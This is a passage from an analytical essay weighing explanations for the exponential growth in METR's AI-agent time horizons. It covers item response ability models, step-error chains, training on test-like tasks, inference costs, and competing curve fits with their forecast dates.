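Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of ability, after rescaling, account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. The match is closer than for the horizons they recalculated with the flexible curve. METR's chart can therefore be read as a chart of steadily rising ability, with human time as a convenient unit. Nguyen and Fithian's method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in the steady rise.

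Epoch AI's capability index gives some independent support for a steady rise in ability. It also comes from item response theory, but it combines many benchmarks and isn't based on how long tasks take people. The index has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, but it rose more slowly before that. A steady rise in ability is therefore a fair description of each period taken separately, as is a constant doubling time.

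This still leaves the question of why difficulty should follow the *logarithm* of human time. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human completion times from AI results, partly infers the relation from METR's exponential trend and a steady rise in ability, so using it to explain the trend would be circular. A METR researcher offers a better reason in the comments on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*. A complicated task consists of several simpler ones. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines three tasks from the level below, human time triples with each level, so the number of levels grows with the logarithm of that time. However, this doesn't explain why each level should be harder for an AI by the same amount.

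The relation may also hold only for some kinds of work. In a note for METR on the limits of time horizons (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming, doesn't correlate with a model's success rate, and says he doesn't know why. Price should be a decent proxy for hours of work, so this result counts against both accounts. Even on METR's suite, Nguyen and Fithian point out, difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate in longer tasks. If it flattens again, horizons will jump without any change in the pace of AI progress.

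### Why repeated runs agree so often

If random slips cause most failures, an agent that repeats a task should often succeed on one attempt and fail on another. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by AI and task, and found that in 83% of the groups, the runs all succeeded or all failed. They would expect about 60% if runs were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Even 60% is high because the suite includes many tasks that are trivial for strong models or hopeless for weak ones.

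The gap suggests that failure often depends on which task the agent gets, rather than on luck during the run. But it doesn't rule out random slips, because the 60% figure is based on the assumption that length alone determines a task's difficulty. Tasks of the same length could have very different error rates.

Tasks of equal length would have to differ a lot in difficulty for repeated runs to agree often. Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 50% on two tasks of equal length. If it succeeds half the time on each, six runs of the same task will all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time. For that to happen half the time, the agent must succeed at about 89% on one task and 11% on the other. If each task is a chain of steps with random fatal errors, the harder task then has about 19 times the accumulated hazard of the easier one, even though both take a person the same time. The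 chain model can fit this, but only if differences between tasks of equal length affect success about as much as very large differences in length do.

Nguyen and Fithian also had to allow for agreement between runs that neither the task's general difficulty nor the AI's general ability explains. For example, a task may be easy for one model and hard for another that is equally able overall. The overall share of agreement doesn't show whether risk rises during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tried to infer this from how agreement changes with task length.

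### Step errors as missing skills

A defender of the chain can reply that a step error can happen because the agent doesn't know how to do the step, as in the account based on gaps in training data, rather than because of a random slip. The horizon formula stays the same, and repeated runs give the same result because the agent lacks the skill in every run.

This reply can even explain why difficulty rises with the logarithm of time. Suppose an agent can do every step easier than its ability *a* and no step harder, and suppose the share of steps beyond it is

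e = 2^(−a)

so that each unit of ability halves the share. By the horizon formula, the agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.693 × 2^a steps. Equivalently, a task of *n* steps requires an ability of about log₂ n + 0.5. A task with twice as many steps is one unit harder, because its hardest step is likely to be harder. On this reading, the chain of steps and the ability account are two descriptions of one process.

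But if this reply is right, a 50% horizon mostly means that the agent can do half the tasks of that length, so rerunning it on a failed task or voting among its answers won't help much. The argument from training compute is also much weaker, because it depends on errors being independent random slips on individual tokens.

Most importantly, the exponential now depends on how the difficulty of steps is distributed. The example assumes that the share of steps too hard for the agent halves with each unit of ability. If very hard steps are rarer than this assumption implies, steady gains in ability will make the horizon grow faster than exponentially. If there is a hardest step, an agent that can do it can do every step, and its horizon becomes infinite. The original argument assumed only a constant fall in the error rate, whereas this version derives that fall from a steady rise in ability and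 a particular distribution of difficulty, which nobody has measured.

### Training on tasks like the test

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, argues that the trend reflects what developers choose to train on. The best models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Descriptions of these tasks are public, and most of the tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which developers have their own reasons to work on. A developer could therefore raise its models' horizons by training on those topics, perhaps without intending to.

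The post gives an example of how much a few tasks can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The model failed all six tasks of two to four hours, and this pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model on cybersecurity because of the risk of misuse, but offers no direct evidence.

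Task selection could produce exponential growth. METR's original 170 tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings, so there are about ten tasks per doubling. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings and each new model solved the ten next-shortest tasks, the horizon would double with each model. The post shows that METR's trend appears even when using only the models' overall scores, without knowing which tasks they passed, and argues that the exponential is therefore almost built into the logistic curve.

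In the comments, METR staff disputed the last point. One of them replaced the logistic with a straight line and still found exponential growth. He attributed it to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time and the models' raw scores on them rising at a roughly steady rate. This explanation restates the ability account in terms of test scores. It also shows how strongly the growth depends on the time scale. According to another commenter, o3 scored 66% on the combined suite, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The nine-point rise from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a threefold increase in the horizon, but the commenter doubted that the best models had become three times as capable in a year.

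The doubt is reasonable, but a time horizon doesn't measure usefulness. A METR researcher replied that an agent with twice the horizon needs help half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more code to understand. He wouldn't be surprised if doubling the horizon sped up work on long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2.

Kwa concedes in his note for METR that benchmark designers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but might do within a year or two, which could bias the selection. He adds that developers can train models on any task that a program can score, so METR would essentially have to build more realistic training environments than the developers do to avoid overestimating real-world performance at all. He still stands by the slope of the long-run trend.

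Nathan Witkin is more critical in *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, 2026). He considers problems specific to HCAST, the source of more than half the tasks, more serious than the suite's lack of realism.

The best test would be to measure horizons on tasks that developers couldn't have trained on. Kwa and colleagues gave early agents a few of METR's own code changes, which they consider uncontaminated. The agents did about as well as expected given how long the tasks took outside contractors. This is some evidence against a large distortion as of early 2025, but the set had only six tasks and can't show a trend. Horizons also grow fast on WeirdML's unusual problems and on OpenAI's internal research tasks, where they start from a much lower level. Selection has probably raised METR's horizons more than their growth rate, though there is less evidence on growth.

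Growth from training on similar tasks is also consistent with the error-rate calculation. If a model practices debugging, its error rate on debugging steps falls and its horizon for debugging grows. The critique casts doubt on the claim that errors are falling at the same rate on other tasks. It also gives a reason to expect the pace of growth to change. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents could explain the faster growth since 2024, and that this could continue or turn out to be a one-time gain.

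### Longer reasoning and larger budgets

Spending more on inference can also let an agent complete longer tasks. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), estimates that over seven years the best models grew 4,000-fold in parameters and about 100,000-fold in tokens generated per task. Efficiency gains offset part of the cost. If the horizon rises as a power of spending per task, and that spending grows exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially.

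Ord compares costs per hour of *human* work. He divides the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon. Using a METR chart of horizon against cost, he looks for each model's lowest hourly rate, which he calls its sweet spot, and the point where extra spending barely lengthens the horizon.

| Agent or worker | Length of task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
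| Human software engineer | any | $120 |
| Grok 4, sweet spot | not stated | $0.40 |
| Grok 4, start of plateau | not stated | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3, sweet spot | not stated | $40 |
| o3, full horizon | 1.5 hours | $350 |

For GPT-5, a 45-minute task costs about $10 and a two-hour task $240, so the budget rises about 25-fold while the horizon rises less than threefold. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes roughly ten times the money, and doubling it every seven months through spending alone would require budgets to grow nearly 50-fold each year. Spending extends the horizon much more before a model reaches its sweet spot, but the horizon of every model on the chart eventually levels off. More spending therefore can't explain the trend without new models that level off at longer horizons.

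Growth in spending could explain part of the trend. On one METR chart, models with longer horizons have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau. On another, which measures budgets in tokens instead of dollars, o1 does better than o3 and GPT-5 on small budgets, so at least some of the newer models' improvement was in their ability to use a larger budget. Ord concludes that growth in spending that can't last is driving part of the trend, and that practical use will lag further and further behind the trend.

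He calls this moderate evidence and lists its weaknesses. The chart covers few models, and he didn't plot cost against release date or fit a trend. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models may also be several times too high, because METR seems to have estimated them from o1's prices. A direct test would give each generation of models the same budget per task and measure how fast horizons grow.

Larger token budgets also work by lowering error rates, since a model that reasons longer can check its work and try alternatives. But the cause of the lower error rate matters for a forecast, because a reduction that comes from writing ten times as much text requires that extra text on every task, while one that comes from learning does not.

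### Must growth become faster than exponential?

All these accounts assume that the growth to be explained is exponential. In his note for METR, Kwa accepts that there is a good argument against extrapolating exponential growth forever: an AI that could do every task a human can would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) builds on this argument. Supporters find it implausible that an AI could reliably complete ten-year projects but need four more slow doublings to manage 160-year ones. Very long projects seem to require the same skills as long ones.

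That intuition fits missing skills much better than random slips. An agent that fails because it lacks some skill can eventually acquire all the skills it needs. But if it makes rare random mistakes that it can't repair, a 160-year project has 16 times as many chances for one as a ten-year project, and the horizon stays finite at any error rate above zero. High agreement between repeated runs suggests missing skills, so it gives the argument some support, although the runs were on hours-long tasks.

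A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a related objection that any AI is a finite system, so its horizon might grow from 10 years to 1,000 and then 10,000 but would always be finite. One of the model's authors agreed that exponentials are generally much more common than faster-than-exponential curves, but maintained that METR's trend is an exception.

An AI that outperforms humans at every task length also wouldn't necessarily have an infinite horizon. The people METR timed succeeded at only about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so an AI that matched them at every length would have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. They often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the true human horizon is surely longer, but it isn't obviously infinite. Human success rates may fall toward zero as tasks get longer, and an AI could stay above them while its own success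 rate also fell toward zero.

Even a sound argument for an eventual bend gives no date for it. The AI Futures model handles the timing with a parameter for how much harder each doubling is than the last. At 1, growth is exponential when progress in AI research is steady. Below 1, each doubling takes less progress than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as its predecessor, all the doublings together take

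D / (1 − d)

months when *d* is below 1, and the horizon is then infinite. The following table assumes a first doubling of four months and gives the months needed for various numbers of doublings.

| Value of *d* | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 15 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| 0.92 | 17 | 28 | 36 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | never |
| 1.05 | 22 | 50 | 86 | never |

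The slowest case is only seven months behind the fastest after five doublings, but more than five years behind after 15. Kwa reports that plausible changes to this parameter move the model's date for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff, between 2028 and 2050. This range depends on the model's other settings. With the settings of one of the model's authors, a purely exponential trend gives 2035.

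*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats this parameter separately from two other influences on the trend. Slower growth in compute and other inputs would slow the trend, and AI systems that speed up AI research would accelerate it. A future acceleration in METR's data could therefore come from easier doublings or from faster research, and the horizons alone wouldn't show which. An agent's improving ability to repair its mistakes could also cause an acceleration.

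### Several curves through the same points

Data on past horizons do not yet show which growth curve is right. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted an item response model to METR's data with four different paths for ability over time, and all four fit about equally well. A straight line in ability gives exponential horizons, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic path gives faster growth, a power law can give faster or slower growth, and a saturating path levels off.

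| Path of ability | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. His estimate of that date barely moved from his starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it. The fits were evidence against a power law slower than exponential.

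A METR researcher suggested that including the earlier models, back to GPT-2, would make the straight line or a slightly faster power law fit better. Moss refitted the curves with all the data and found even smaller differences between them, though no single smooth curve fit the change of pace around 2024 well. Moss notes that his date ranges are too narrow because he treated the human times as exactly known.

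Moss's other main claim, that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, is weaker. He distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a randomly chosen one, which may be far harder. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Moss calculates 21 minutes for average tasks and less than one minute for random ones. METR staff replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks. Barry, whose own model makes the same distinction, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspects that Moss counted errors in estimates of human completion times as real differences in difficulty. The dispute affects the level of the 80% horizon much more than its growth. In Moss's exponential version, using randomly chosen tasks delays a one-month horizon by about 20 months.
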